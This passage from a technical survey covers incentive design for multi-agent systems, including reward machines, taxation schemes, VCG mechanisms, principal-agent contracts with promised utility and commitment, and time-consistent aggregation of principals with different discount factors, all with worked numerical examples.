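There are infinitely many reward machines, so a program can't try them all. Najib and Perelli instead treat the machine as one more player. They build a larger game with a player 0, who at every step chooses a list of payments within the budget β. The state of the larger game records the latest payments, and player 0 has the same payoff as the designer. A reward machine and a finite-memory strategy for player 0 both read the state, update their memory and output payments, so each converts directly into the other.

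The program then looks for combinations of strategies in which none of the original players can gain by changing its own strategy. This test doesn't apply to player 0, because the designer fixes the machine in advance and can't change it once the agents have responded. To find the best payoff for the designer, the program repeatedly halves a range of values and checks each time whether such an equilibrium gives the designer a payoff in the upper half. When the range is narrower than ε, the program converts player 0's strategy in the equilibrium it has found into a reward machine.

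This works for weak improvement, where the designer wants the best combination of a machine and an equilibrium. For strong improvement, the program must find the worst equilibrium for each machine and then choose the machine whose worst equilibrium is best. Najib and Perelli's published procedure for this case instead takes the worst result over machines and equilibria together. One of those machines gives no reward, so the result can't exceed the worst case in the original game, and apart from approximation error the procedure can never report an improvement. In the robot example, it would miss the machine that guarantees 2/3.

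Najib and Perelli state that both problems can be solved in polynomial time by an algorithm that can get instant answers to any question in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. The flaw in the procedure leaves that claim unsupported for strong improvement, but it doesn't affect their lower bounds. They show that deciding strong improvement is at least as hard as deciding whether a map has a route that visits every place exactly once, and that deciding weak improvement is at least as hard as deciding that a map has no such route. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for either problem.

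Results for static subsidies also suggest that the strong problem is harder. For a restricted class of formulas about events that recur forever, Gutierrez and colleagues prove that the weak problem is among the hardest in NP, while the strong problem belongs to the next level of difficulty above NP. For general temporal formulas the difference disappears, and both problems are as hard as any solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

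In a related problem, the designer makes moves in the game instead of paying the players. Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives*, study a system that announces its strategy before the other players respond with an equilibrium that remains stable after every possible history. Their algorithm takes doubly exponential time in general. With a fixed number of players it takes exponential time, or polynomial time if each player only wants to reach some target.

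### Taxes and goals that money cannot outweigh

*Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) shows more clearly what memory adds, because the designer can charge any non-negative amount, however small. Each agent has a goal, written in temporal logic, and also wants to keep its average cost low. A static scheme here is one fixed table of taxes, and a dynamic scheme is a finite machine that outputs a new table at every step.

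In one example, two robots in a grid have the sole goal of never crashing into each other. The designer wants the robots to pick apples and carry them to a basket. At first no action has a cost, so infinitely many behaviours are equilibria, and the robots have no reason to choose one that involves apples. The designer can give them a reason by imposing taxes.

However, taxes can never persuade a robot to crash. Hyland and colleagues assume that an agent always puts its goal before its costs, and express this by giving agent i the utility

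- 1 + cᵢ* − Cᵢ if it achieves its goal;
- −Cᵢ if it does not.

Here Cᵢ is the agent's average cost and cᵢ* is the highest cost it could face in one step, taxes included. If cᵢ* is 100, achieving the goal at the highest possible cost gives 1 + 100 − 100 = 1, while failing at no cost gives 0. A higher tax can't make the agent give up its goal, because it raises cᵢ* as well. The assumption suits a hard safety rule better than a firm that would break a promise for enough money. The agents in Najib and Perelli's model have no such goals, and enough money can get them to do anything the budget allows.

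Hyland and colleagues then ask when the designer can make an objective hold in some Nash equilibrium, and when in all of them. Memory doesn't help the designer make it hold in some equilibrium. If the game had no costs, an agent would change its strategy only to turn failure into success. That change remains worthwhile under any taxes, because agents put their goals before costs. Taxes can therefore remove equilibria from the cost-free game but never add any. A static scheme can also recreate the cost-free game by taxing every action up to the same total cost. So if any scheme makes the objective hold in some equilibrium, this flat static tax does too. The guarantee is weak, because the flat tax gives the agents no reason to prefer the designer's equilibrium to any other.

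For "all", dynamic schemes are strictly more powerful. A game with two agents proves this. Both agents want to keep returning forever to place A or place B. The designer wants them to use A and never visit B or a third place, C. A static tax on B and C can stop the agents from returning there forever, but it can't prevent a finite number of visits. An agent that visits B ten times and then settles at A pays the tax ten times, which doesn't change its long-run average.

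A dynamic scheme can charge low taxes until the first visit to B or C, and high taxes at every step from then on. A single visit then raises the average cost permanently. In any combination of strategies that includes such a visit, some agent can avoid it, still achieve its goal and pay less, so the only equilibria that remain are those without visits to B or C.

The result depends on agents caring only about long-run averages. If they discounted the future, a single visit would affect their total cost, and a large enough static tax could deter it. The dynamic scheme also has a drawback, since one accidental visit would trigger the high taxes permanently.

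### Which equilibria taxes can remove

To make an objective hold in every equilibrium, the designer has to remove all the equilibria that violate it while leaving at least one that doesn't. A tax removes an equilibrium by giving some agent a reason to deviate. Hyland and colleagues draw these deviations as a graph, with an arrow from one combination of strategies to another whenever the designer wants a particular agent to prefer the second. They prove that taxes can remove a finite set of combinations exactly when there is a finite graph with two properties:

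- From every combination in the set, at least one arrow leads away. The agent that follows the arrow must not lose a goal it was achieving, and its change of strategy must alter what actually happens in the game.
- Every cycle of arrows involves at least two agents.

The second property is needed because taxes depend only on observed events. Suppose a single agent chooses between two routes, and the designer wants to rule out both. To rule out either route, the designer must make the other cheaper. No taxes can do this for both routes at once, so the designer needs a third route for the agent to prefer.

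With two agents, a cycle causes no contradiction. Suppose each agent chooses left or right, and the designer taxes agent 1 when their choices differ and agent 2 when they match. Whatever they choose, one of them wants to switch, so none of the four combinations is an equilibrium. Najib and Perelli use the same device in one of their proofs, with payments instead of taxes. The device works only because both models leave out randomised strategies. If each agent tossed a fair coin, neither could gain by changing strategy, so the game would have an equilibrium.

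The theorem covers finite sets of bad equilibria, but a game that lasts forever usually has infinitely many. The theorem applies directly if the agents' strategies have bounded memory, which is a reasonable assumption for real software. Without this limit, the designer may need to consider an infinite graph and use a tax machine with infinite memory.

This also affects computing time. Deciding whether taxes can make an objective hold in some equilibrium takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, even for static taxes. Deciding whether they can make it hold in all equilibria is at least as hard. Hyland and colleagues left the exact difficulty of this second problem open, but conjectured that doubly exponential time isn't enough.

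Later work extends the comparison to goals that agents can achieve to varying degrees. *Incentive design for rational agents* (2024) uses a logic whose formulas take numerical values rather than true or false, and again finds dynamic schemes more powerful than static ones. It also shows how to construct a scheme for several kinds of equilibrium besides Nash equilibrium. Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, develops both lines of work and adds a setting without an outside designer, in which agents influence each other by transferring limited resources.

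### Pricing harm when everything depends on history

So far, the designer has known which acts to tax. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) instead uses the agents' own valuations to set the price of the harm they do to each other. Its environment is also more general, because the next observations and rewards can depend on everything all the agents have done and seen, even if no finite machine can summarise that history.

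At each step, every agent i submits a valuation vᵢ, which assigns a number to each possible joint action. The mechanism chooses the joint action a* with the highest total and charges agent i

pᵢ = max_b Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(b) − Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(a*).

The first term is the highest total value the other agents could get if agent i's preferences were ignored. The second is the total value they get from the chosen action. The difference is the harm that agent i causes the others by taking part. This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. An auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid is a simple case.

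Ng and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a factory that has enough material for two units of a perishable product and can make one unit per step. Three customers want one unit each, which they value at 100, 80 and 60. The first two are already at the factory, and the third is one step away. If the two at the factory take the units, each pays 60, whichever of them goes first. This is the value the third customer loses by going without.

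The first buyer pays for harm to someone who hasn't arrived and who submits a valuation of zero at that step, because that harm affects the second customer's valuation. The second customer knows that waiting means paying 60 in the next step, so it values waiting at only 80 − 60 = 20. By going first, the first customer leaves the second worse off by 80 − 20 = 60. Valuations of this kind also depend on the past, since a customer who has already bought a unit attaches no value to another.

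For the scheme to work in general, an agent's valuation must be its expected future rewards minus its expected future charges. Ng and colleagues prove that each agent then does best by submitting this valuation truthfully, provided the others do the same. The agent's expected net gain equals the total value to everyone minus a term it can't influence, so it gains most from the joint action with the highest true total. The mechanism picks that action if the agent is truthful.

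The agents also have to agree on how to form their valuations. Suppose only one of two agents can enter a tunnel, and the treasure inside is worth 100 to the first and 90 to the second. If both submit those values, the first enters and pays 90. If the first subtracts the expected charge of 90 and the second doesn't, their valuations are 10 and 90, and the treasure goes to the agent that values it less. If both subtract their expected charges, the valuations are 10 and 0, and the first enters and pays nothing.

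The proof assumes that every agent knows exactly how the environment behaves, which Ng and colleagues call an extreme assumption. They tried alternatives that need less knowledge, but each one either failed to maximise total welfare in some cases or gave agents a reason to misreport. In practice, agents would have to learn their valuations from experience, and the proof doesn't cover the errors they would make while learning. The mechanism also chooses every agent's actions, so the designer needs far more control than one who can only add payments to an existing game. It charges agents only for harm to parties that submit a valuation. A shared resource such as a fishery can count as an agent with no actions of its own, but someone has to decide what valuation to submit for it.

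Park, Lee and colleagues design contracts for several reinforcement learning agents that are still learning in a changing environment. They point out that earlier methods often assumed a static setting or ignored how the agents learn. A contract must make each agent willing both to take part and to do as asked. Few contracts meet both conditions, so a good one is hard to find.

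## Promises of future pay and the need for commitment

Designers can tax or subsidise only the acts they can observe. Equilibrium design usually assumes that the designer sees every move. But an employer may see only whether a job succeeded, and a company that delegates programming to a software agent may see the finished code without knowing how carefully the agent tested it. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. The designer has to base pay on outcomes, which depend partly on effort and partly on luck.

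*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting et al., 2024) describes the standard one-round version. The designer offers a contract that lists a payment for each possible outcome, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected pay minus cost. To find the best contract, the designer works out the least it must pay to get the agent to choose each action, then picks the action that leaves the most profit. Payments can't be negative, so the designer can't charge an entry fee or fine the agent for failure. This often leaves the agent with a surplus, which a designer who keeps a record of the past can use.

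### A bonus that also pays for the route

The following example is invented, not taken from the literature. An agent's final task succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent makes an effort, which costs it 0.2, and with probability 0.4 if it doesn't. The designer pays a bonus b for success and nothing for failure. Effort is worth the agent's while if

0.8b − 0.2 ≥ 0.4b,

so the bonus must be at least 0.5. At 0.5, the agent expects 0.4 in pay and keeps 0.2 after the cost of its effort. (It would also expect 0.2 without effort. The usual assumption is that an indifferent agent does what the designer wants, and a slightly larger bonus would settle the matter.) The designer would like to recover the surplus of 0.2 but can't charge for it, and a smaller bonus would get no effort.

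Now suppose the agent can reach the final task by one of two routes. The designer prefers the good route, which costs the agent 0.15, while the bad route is free. The designer sees which route the agent takes, but both lead to the same final state. Under a memoryless scheme, payments depend only on the current step and state and on what happens next, so the designer has to offer the same bonus after either route. The agent collects its surplus of 0.2 both ways, so the designer must pay another 0.15 to get it to take the good route.

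A history-dependent scheme can offer the bonus only to agents that took the good route. That route is then worth 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 to the agent and the bad one is worth nothing, so the agent chooses the good route without further payment. The designer's expected payment is 0.4 instead of 0.55.

Memory creates no new value here. The agent does the same work as before but keeps 0.05 instead of 0.2. The surplus also limits the saving, so if the good route cost 0.3, the designer would have to add 0.1.

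### Why memory helps, and why doing without it is hard

*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect in tasks with any fixed number of steps, H. The agent is far-sighted, meaning it maximises its expected pay minus costs over the whole task. Before the task starts, the designer commits to a plan that specifies a contract and a recommended action for every possible history. These histories contain the actions the designer recommended, because the designer never sees the ones the agent took.

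Their proof that memory can help uses a similar example. The good route costs the agent 1/4 and is worth 1 to the designer. At the final task, full effort costs 1/2 and always produces an outcome worth 2, while weaker effort costs 1/8 and produces that outcome half the time. A bonus of 3/4 is just enough to induce full effort and leaves the agent a surplus of 1/4, equal to the cost of the good route. By withholding the bonus after the bad route, the designer earns 1 + 2 − 3/4 = 9/4, compared with 2 under the best memoryless scheme.

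Finding the best memoryless scheme is also hard. Bollini and colleagues prove that even getting within a certain constant fraction of the best is NP-hard. Their proof builds a payment problem out of a known hard problem, finding a small vertex cover in a network. A vertex cover is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every link.

In this construction, the agent usually starts on a link and can move, at a cost of 1/4, to the node at either end, where it faces a final task. Only a high bonus of 3/4 for that task leaves the agent enough surplus to cover the cost of moving. One time in ten, however, the agent starts elsewhere and arrives at a random node for free, and then the designer would do better by 1/8 with a low bonus of 1/4 than with the high one. The designer therefore wants high bonuses at as few nodes as possible but needs one at an end of every link, which amounts to finding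 a smallest vertex cover.

With memory, the designer can offer 3/4 to an agent that arrived along a link and 1/4 to one that arrived for free. The bonus at a node no longer has to be the same for every agent, so the designer doesn't have to find a vertex cover.

Memory doesn't always make the designer's calculations easier. In *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, the designer sees every action but doesn't know which of several possible sets of motives the agent has, and the agent looks only one step ahead. If each offer depends only on the current state and action, the problem is NP-complete. If offers may depend on the history, it becomes PSPACE-hard, at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of computer memory. The history is useful because the agent's earlier responses reveal something about its motives. If the designer knows the motives from the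 start, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

### One number in place of the history

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a plan covering every history would be far too long to write down. Bollini and colleagues replace the history with promised utility, which is the agent's expected future pay minus its costs, as committed to by the designer. The contract then depends only on the step, the state and the promised utility.

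Suppose the agent is in state s with promised utility w, and the designer recommends action a, which costs c(a). Let p(s′) be the payment if the next state is s′, and w(s′) the promised utility from then on. The designer keeps its promise if

w = Σ P(s′ | s, a)[p(s′) + w(s′)] − c(a),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The agent is willing to follow the recommendation if, for every other action â,

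Σ P(s′ | s, a)[p(s′) + w(s′)] − c(a) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, â)[p(s′) + w(s′)] − c(â).

The same payments and promises appear on both sides because the designer sees only the next state and can't tell whether the agent obeyed. Disobedience changes only the probabilities of the next state and the agent's cost. Payments and promises are added together, so a credible promise of 0.1 motivates the agent exactly as much as 0.1 in cash.

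One number, the promised utility, is enough because the agent's earlier decisions depend on the future only through what it expects to receive. If two histories lead to the same state with the same promised utility, the designer can use the more profitable of the two continuations after both histories without changing the agent's earlier incentives. Bollini and colleagues prove that some scheme of this form does as well as the best scheme that uses the whole history.

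In the route example, the promises are:

| Stage | Promised utility | The designer's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | nothing yet; recommends the good route |
| Final task, after the good route | 0.2 | 0.5 for success |
| Final task, after the bad route | 0 | nothing |

The designer could also promise other amounts. Suppose success is worth 2. With a promise of 0.2, the designer expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.4 = 1.2 from the final task. With a promise of 0, the agent makes no effort and the designer expects 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. To keep a promise in between, the designer can hold a lottery before the agent starts work and offer the bonus only if the agent wins. To keep a promise above 0.2, it can add cash. The designer's best expected profit from the final task is therefore

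- 0.8 + 2w if w is at most 0.2;
- 1.4 − w if w is larger.

The algorithm of Bollini and colleagues fills in a table of such values for every state, working backwards from the last step. It considers only promises that are multiples of a small amount δ. For each promise, it searches for the payments, next promises and recommendation probabilities that benefit the designer most. This search is difficult to do exactly, so the algorithm first allows the next promises to be any numbers, which turns the search into a linear program, and then rounds them to multiples of δ.

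Promised utility is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. The idea of using it to summarize a repeated contract goes back to *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* (Spear and Srivastava, 1987), and the study of memory in such contracts goes back to *Repeated Moral Hazard* (Rogerson, 1985). Bollini and colleagues took their version from more recent work on persuasion, where a promise set only a minimum for the agent's utility. In their model, the promise must equal the utility the agent will get.

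### Repairing a scheme that is almost incentive compatible

Because of rounding, the designer keeps its promises only approximately. If the agent followed every recommendation, the designer would earn at least the best achievable profit, but the agent may be able to gain up to a small amount ε by disobeying.

Even a small gain to the agent from skipping effort can greatly reduce the designer's earnings. In the route example, a bonus of 0.49 gives the agent 0.192 with effort and 0.196 without. If the agent made the effort anyway, the designer would earn 0.8 × (2 − 0.49) ≈ 1.21, slightly more than the true optimum of 1.2. But the agent gains 0.004 by making no effort, so the designer earns only 0.60.

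To fix this, Bollini and colleagues extend a known method for one-round contracts. They replace every payment p by

p′ = (1 − √ε)p + √ε r,

where r is the designer's reward for the same step. The agent now receives its old pay plus a share √ε of what used to be the designer's profit. Disobedience gains it at most ε under the old payments, so it won't disobey if that would lower the old profit by more than ε/√ε = √ε. The designer also gives away a share √ε of a profit that can't exceed H, since the reward is at most 1 per step. The total loss is therefore at most (H + 1)√ε.

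With the bonus of 0.49, ε is 0.004 and the agent's share is about 6.3%. The bonus rises to about 0.59, so the agent makes the effort and the designer earns about 1.13. Raising the bonus to 0.5 would be cheaper in this small example, but the general method doesn't require knowing which recommendations the agent would ignore. The algorithm then replaces the old recommendations with the actions the agent now prefers and recalculates the promises.

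The procedure takes polynomial time, but the guarantee requires a very fine grid. To come within 0.1 of the optimum over ten steps, with payments capped at 1, the designer needs ε ≈ 0.00008. Setting δ to ε/(4H²), as prescribed, gives about 48 million possible promises for each state at each step. The proof shows that good history-dependent schemes are far easier to compute than good memoryless ones, but a practical program would need a coarser grid, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

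### Whether the designer would carry out the threat

The route scheme depends on a threat to withhold the bonus after the bad route. If the agent takes the bad route anyway, the designer can't undo that and still wants the final task to succeed. Offering the bonus then gives the designer 1.2, while withholding it gives 0.8, so carrying out the threat leaves the designer 0.4 worse off. An agent that expects the designer to reconsider will take the bad route and wait for the bonus. A data buyer that threatens to drop a contributor after one bad batch has a similar problem if it still needs the contributor's data.

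The designer can make a milder threat. The agent gets 0.05 by taking the good route, so the designer can promise it up to 0.05 after the bad one, for example by still offering the bonus a quarter of the time. This reduces the designer's loss from carrying out the threat to 0.3, but the designer would still rather not carry it out.

Promises of deferred pay, like threats, are believable only if the designer can commit to them. The designer's profit from the final task is highest at a promised utility of 0.2, so a designer that is free to reconsider will return to 0.2 whatever it promised. If it had promised 0.3 as a reward for earlier, more demanding work, it would withhold the extra 0.1 once that work was done.

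Ivanov and colleagues rule out such threats and promises by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The designer's contract must be the most profitable one from every state onwards, including states the agent should never reach. In the route example, the designer must offer the bonus after both routes and pay 0.15 for the good one. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement can cost the designer money, but consider it more realistic. It also suits reinforcement learning, because each side faces an ordinary decision process when the other's policy is fixed. Their method solves the two processes in turn and, for a task with T steps, reaches an equilibrium within T + 1 rounds.

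Their main example shows that commitment can be valuable even without extra memory. The agent performs a task twice, and each success is worth 14/9 to the designer. An action that costs the agent 0.8 succeeds with probability 0.9, and a free one succeeds with probability 0.1. A bonus of 1 for success is just enough to make the agent choose the costly action, and it leaves the agent an expected surplus of 0.1. A designer who reconsiders at each step offers that bonus both times and expects to earn 0.5 each time, or 1 in total. A designer who can commit can instead announce that there will be no second bonus if the first attempt fails. Succeeding the first time is then worth an extra 0.1 to the agent, so a first bonus of 0.9 is enough, and the designer's expected profit rises to about 1.056. This scheme is memoryless because the second state shows whether the first attempt succeeded.

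Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar model, in which payments depend only on the step, the current state and the next state. Their designer does commit to a set of contracts at the start of each episode, but they compute the contracts by backward induction, choosing the most profitable one in every state given what will happen later. The contracts therefore can't include a threat that the designer would regret carrying out, so Bollini and colleagues treat the result as a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

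These contracts, which Wu and colleagues describe as optimal, aren't always optimal for a designer who can commit. In the example with two attempts, backward induction finds the scheme that earns 1, although another scheme earns 1.056. The hardness proof of Bollini and colleagues also supports this, because if backward induction always found the best memoryless scheme for a committed designer, it would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

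Which assumption is appropriate depends on whether the designer can bind itself to a payment rule. Bollini and colleagues mention blockchain-based smart contracts as an application of such models, and a payment rule that runs as code nobody can edit is a plausible form of commitment. A manager who decides on bonuses each quarter is much less able to commit. Commitment also obliges the designer to punish accidents. If one agent in twenty ends up on the bad route through no fault of its own, the designer loses 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 per agent on average by withholding the bonus, which is still much less than the 0.15 that the threat saves.

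Commitment matters less when the designer can see the agent's actions, because the designer then need not leave the agent a surplus. *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives* (Savas, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the designer knows the agent's rewards and how far ahead it plans. To get the action it wants, the designer pays the difference in value between the agent's favourite action and that one, plus an arbitrarily small extra. The agent ends up barely better off than without any incentives, so the designer has almost nothing to threaten to take away. Savas and colleagues can compute these payments in polynomial time, even for goals that involve a sequence of events, such as visiting one region before another. Ivanov and colleagues likewise find that when the designer observes actions, their equilibrium is also the best outcome for a designer who can commit.

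### When other agents' effort is hidden too

When there are several agents, each one's pay may depend on work that neither it nor the designer can see. Tian (2026) develops a general framework for this in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*. At each step, the agents report private information to the designer, such as their abilities and goals. The designer decides what each agent is allowed to do and recommends an action, and the agents then act unobserved. Future pay can be money or permissions, such as access to tools or a wider deployment.

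As in the single-agent model, each agent must be willing to follow its recommendation, and the designer must keep its promises. Each agent must also be willing to report truthfully, even though it could lie and then choose whatever action best suits the lie.

Tian shows how agents' incentives to obey become linked. Suppose an agent would choose action a⁰ if left alone, and that moving to another action a costs it (k/2)(a − a⁰)². Under suitable smoothness conditions, it will choose the recommended action a* exactly when

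k(a* − a⁰) = R′ + γV′.

The left side is the cost of moving slightly further from a⁰. On the right, R′ is the resulting increase in the agent's expected current pay, V′ is the increase in its expected future utility, and γ is the discount factor. For instance, if k = 1 and the recommended action is 0.6 above a⁰, the right side must equal 0.6. If current pay can contribute at most 0.4, future utility must contribute at least 0.2, so V′ must be at least 0.22 when γ = 0.9.

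Both R′ and V′ are averages over the agent's beliefs about what the others are doing. A recommendation can therefore stop working because those beliefs have changed, even if the agent's own contract and costs are the same.

An invented extension of the final task, in which two agents work together, illustrates this. Working costs each agent 0.2. The task succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.4 if only one does, and 0.2 if neither does. Each agent receives a bonus of 0.5 for success. If an agent expects the other to work, its expected payoff after the cost of effort is 0.2 whether it works or not, so it is just willing to work, as before. If it expects the other to be idle, its expected payoff is 0 from working and 0.1 from being idle, and it would need a bonus of 1 to be willing to work.

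The bonus of 0.5 therefore allows one equilibrium in which both agents work and another in which neither does. Tian counts a scheme as successful if at least one of its equilibria has the desired outcome, which is the weaker of the two standards in equilibrium design. To rule out the second equilibrium, the designer could offer one agent a bonus slightly above 1 and the other a bonus slightly above 0.5. The first agent would then work whatever it expected the other to do, and the second, knowing this, would work too. The designer's expected payment would rise from 0.8 to about 1.2.

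Ivanov and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring each agent's recommended action to be best for it whatever the others do. To achieve this, they assume the designer can see the agents' actions and let payments depend on what all the agents did. They tested the approach in 2024 on the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins on a grid and earn 1 for a coin of their own colour and 0.2 for one of the other's. The designer's payments came to just over 30% of the agents' total reward. New agents trained under the learned payments followed the recommendations in about 80% to 90% of states, and together earned about as much as fully cooperative agents. Spending the same amount on a fixed percentage increase in rewards worked much less well.

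Hidden action also makes it harder to summarise the past when there are several agents. Tian's equations can replace the full history with a compact record only if the record, together with an agent's current private information, captures everything relevant to that agent's beliefs about the others. Otherwise, the calculation must keep track of what each agent has privately seen. Even where one promised utility per agent is enough, the table of promises grows quickly with the number of agents. With 100 possible promises for each of three agents, it needs a million entries per state.

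Tian also assumes that the designer commits to the whole scheme at the start. That assumption can be harder to justify with several agents, because punishing one may reduce another's effort. Suppose the designer withholds the first agent's bonus on the joint task because it took a bad route earlier. The first agent then makes no effort, and if the second finds out, it stops working too. The chance of success then falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If success is worth 2, the designer's expected profit falls from 0.8 to 0.3, a loss of 0.5, compared with a loss of 0.4 when there was only one agent.

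## Serving several principals who discount the future differently

A designer that can't commit may abandon its own plan when the time comes to carry it out. An agent that serves several principals can do the same, even if each principal is consistent over time. A patient principal and an impatient one disagree about how much a delayed payoff is worth, and the disagreement shrinks as the payoff gets closer, so the best compromise between them may change over time.

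Pitis (2023) argues in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that an agent serving several principals who discount the future differently needs a history-dependent reward, even if each principal's own reward is Markovian.

### Work and play

In Pitis's example, an agent either works or plays each day. A day of play earns 0.5 from an objective with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work earns 0.3 from an objective with a discount factor of 0.9. The objectives could be one person's competing motives or two principals who share an assistant. The agent adds up the two discounted totals.

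| Plan | Total from play | Total from work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent replans tomorrow, it faces the same table and plays again. It postpones work every day and ends up with the worst plan of the four.

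Today, starting work tomorrow is worth 2.70, while playing tomorrow and starting work the day after is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68. Tomorrow, the same options will be worth 3.00 and 3.20. The preference reverses because a day's delay halves the value of play but reduces the value of work by only a tenth.

No Markovian reward can make "play once, then work" the only optimal plan. Every ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy that uses no memory, and because the example has a single state, such a policy must behave the same way every day.

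### Why the discount factors must be equal

Pitis generalises the example with a theorem that rests on these premises:

- Expected utility: each principal, and the agent, ranks uncertain plans by the average of some numerical value.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent's ranking today of what to do tomorrow matches its ranking when tomorrow comes. The same holds for each principal.
- Pareto indifference: if every principal is indifferent between two plans, so is the agent.
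- Technical conditions: the method of combining preferences must work for any set of principals, and each principal's preferences must make some difference.

The economist John Harsanyi proved that expected utility and Pareto indifference imply that the agent's value for a plan is a weighted sum of the principals' values, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant. The weights are the same in every state. Expected utility and dynamic consistency imply that the agent's value is also today's reward plus a discount factor γ times the value of what follows.

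Now compare two plans, A and B, that begin with the same action in the same state, so that today's rewards cancel. Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which A is better than B for each principal from tomorrow on. Discounting for each principal and then adding gives the left side below, and adding first and then discounting gives the right side:

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

This must hold for every such pair of plans. If principal 1 is indifferent between A and B, then D₁ = 0 and γ must equal γ₂. If principal 2 is indifferent instead, γ must equal γ₁. The two principals must therefore have the same discount factor, which contradicts the condition that the method work for any principals. If they do share a discount factor, a weighted sum of their rewards is enough.

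Economists had already proved similar results for streams of consumption. Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) found that a planner who respects unanimous preferences and ignores the past can rank streams the same way at every delay only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) proved that if members of a group share one stream of consumption and their discount factors differ at all, any method of combining their preferences that respects unanimity must either follow a single member's preferences or be time-inconsistent. Pitis's version covers decision processes with states and actions, and allows discount factors to vary with both.

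### Weights that change over time

Pitis escapes the contradiction by keeping the axioms but applying them separately after each history, so the weights no longer have to be the same everywhere. The same algebra then shows that each principal's weight must shrink in proportion to that principal's discount factor. The agent tracks one extra number yᵢ per principal, which starts at 1 and changes after each step to

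yᵢγᵢ/γ.

The combined reward for a step is the sum of wᵢyᵢRᵢ, where Rᵢ is principal i's reward. Adding each yᵢ to the state makes this reward Markovian again, much as the product construction does by adding a reward machine's state.

If both weights in the work-and-play example start at 1 and γ is 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play is multiplied by 5/9 each day.

| Day | yᵢ for play | Reward for playing | Reward for working | Choice |
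|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | play |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.3 | work |
| 3 | 0.309 | 0.154 | 0.3 | work |

An agent that replans on day 2 now chooses to work, so it carries out the plan worth 3.20. Changing γ would scale both numbers equally, so the agent would make the same choices.

Pitis describes the agent as having to remember that it has already played, but here it needs only the date, because the number for play is 0.556 on day 2 whether the agent played or worked on day 1. Past actions matter when discount factors vary with actions. For example, if play's discount factor were 0.5 after a day of play and 0.9 after a day of work, the number for play would fall only after days of play, so it would depend on how often the agent had played.

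Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) prove in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* that a step counter is always enough memory for an agent to maximise the sum of its principals' discounted payoffs when each principal has a fixed discount factor. For example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expand it, each loses $1 million in the year of the work and earns $6 million a year afterwards. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their combined discounted payoff is $13 million if they expand at once, $13.5 million if they never expand, and about $14.1 million if they expand after exactly two years. Alice and Bob receive identical payments, so differences in patience alone can create the need for memory.

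A manager who can't keep track of the date does better by expanding with probability 1/4 each year, which is worth about $13.7 million, than by following any fixed rule. (Bahmani and colleagues give 1/4 as the probability of waiting, but their figure is correct only if it is the probability of expanding.)

Their algorithm for finding the best strategy first works out which policy the most patient principal would want, using the others' preferences only to break ties. The agent can always follow that policy in the long run, because the other principals' stakes shrink faster. The algorithm then works backwards through the early steps, where departing from that policy may still be better. This takes polynomial time unless two discount factors are extremely close. Deciding whether a memoryless strategy can reach a given total is NP-hard, so allowing memory makes the problem easier, as it did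 for Bollini and colleagues' payment schemes.

All these methods assume the discount factors are known. If the agent had to ask principals for them, the rule would not be incentive compatible, because an impatient principal could gain by overstating its patience. Suppose the principal who values play claimed a discount factor of 0.9. Its weight would never fall, and the agent would play every day. At the principal's true discount factor, playing every day is worth 1.00, twice the value of a single day of play.

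### Does a group have to be consistent?

Jackson and Yariv illustrate inconsistency with a couple, Constantine and Patience, whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. The couple chooses between 10 units of utility each today and 15 each tomorrow. Their discounted utilities sum to 20 for the first option and 19.5 for the second, so they take the 10. If both options are delayed by a day, the sums are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, subjects chose payment streams for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects showed the same bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

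Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this conflates time consistency, which means sticking to a plan as time passes, with time invariance, which means ranking future streams the same way whatever the date. The two are equivalent for one person with a constant discount factor, but a group whose members differ in patience can satisfy only one of them. Millner and Heal also point out that the laboratory subjects made one-off choices and never had the chance to revise a plan. They prove that a group is time-consistent exactly when each member's weight is multiplied each period by that member's discount factor, the rule that Pitis later extended to decision processes.

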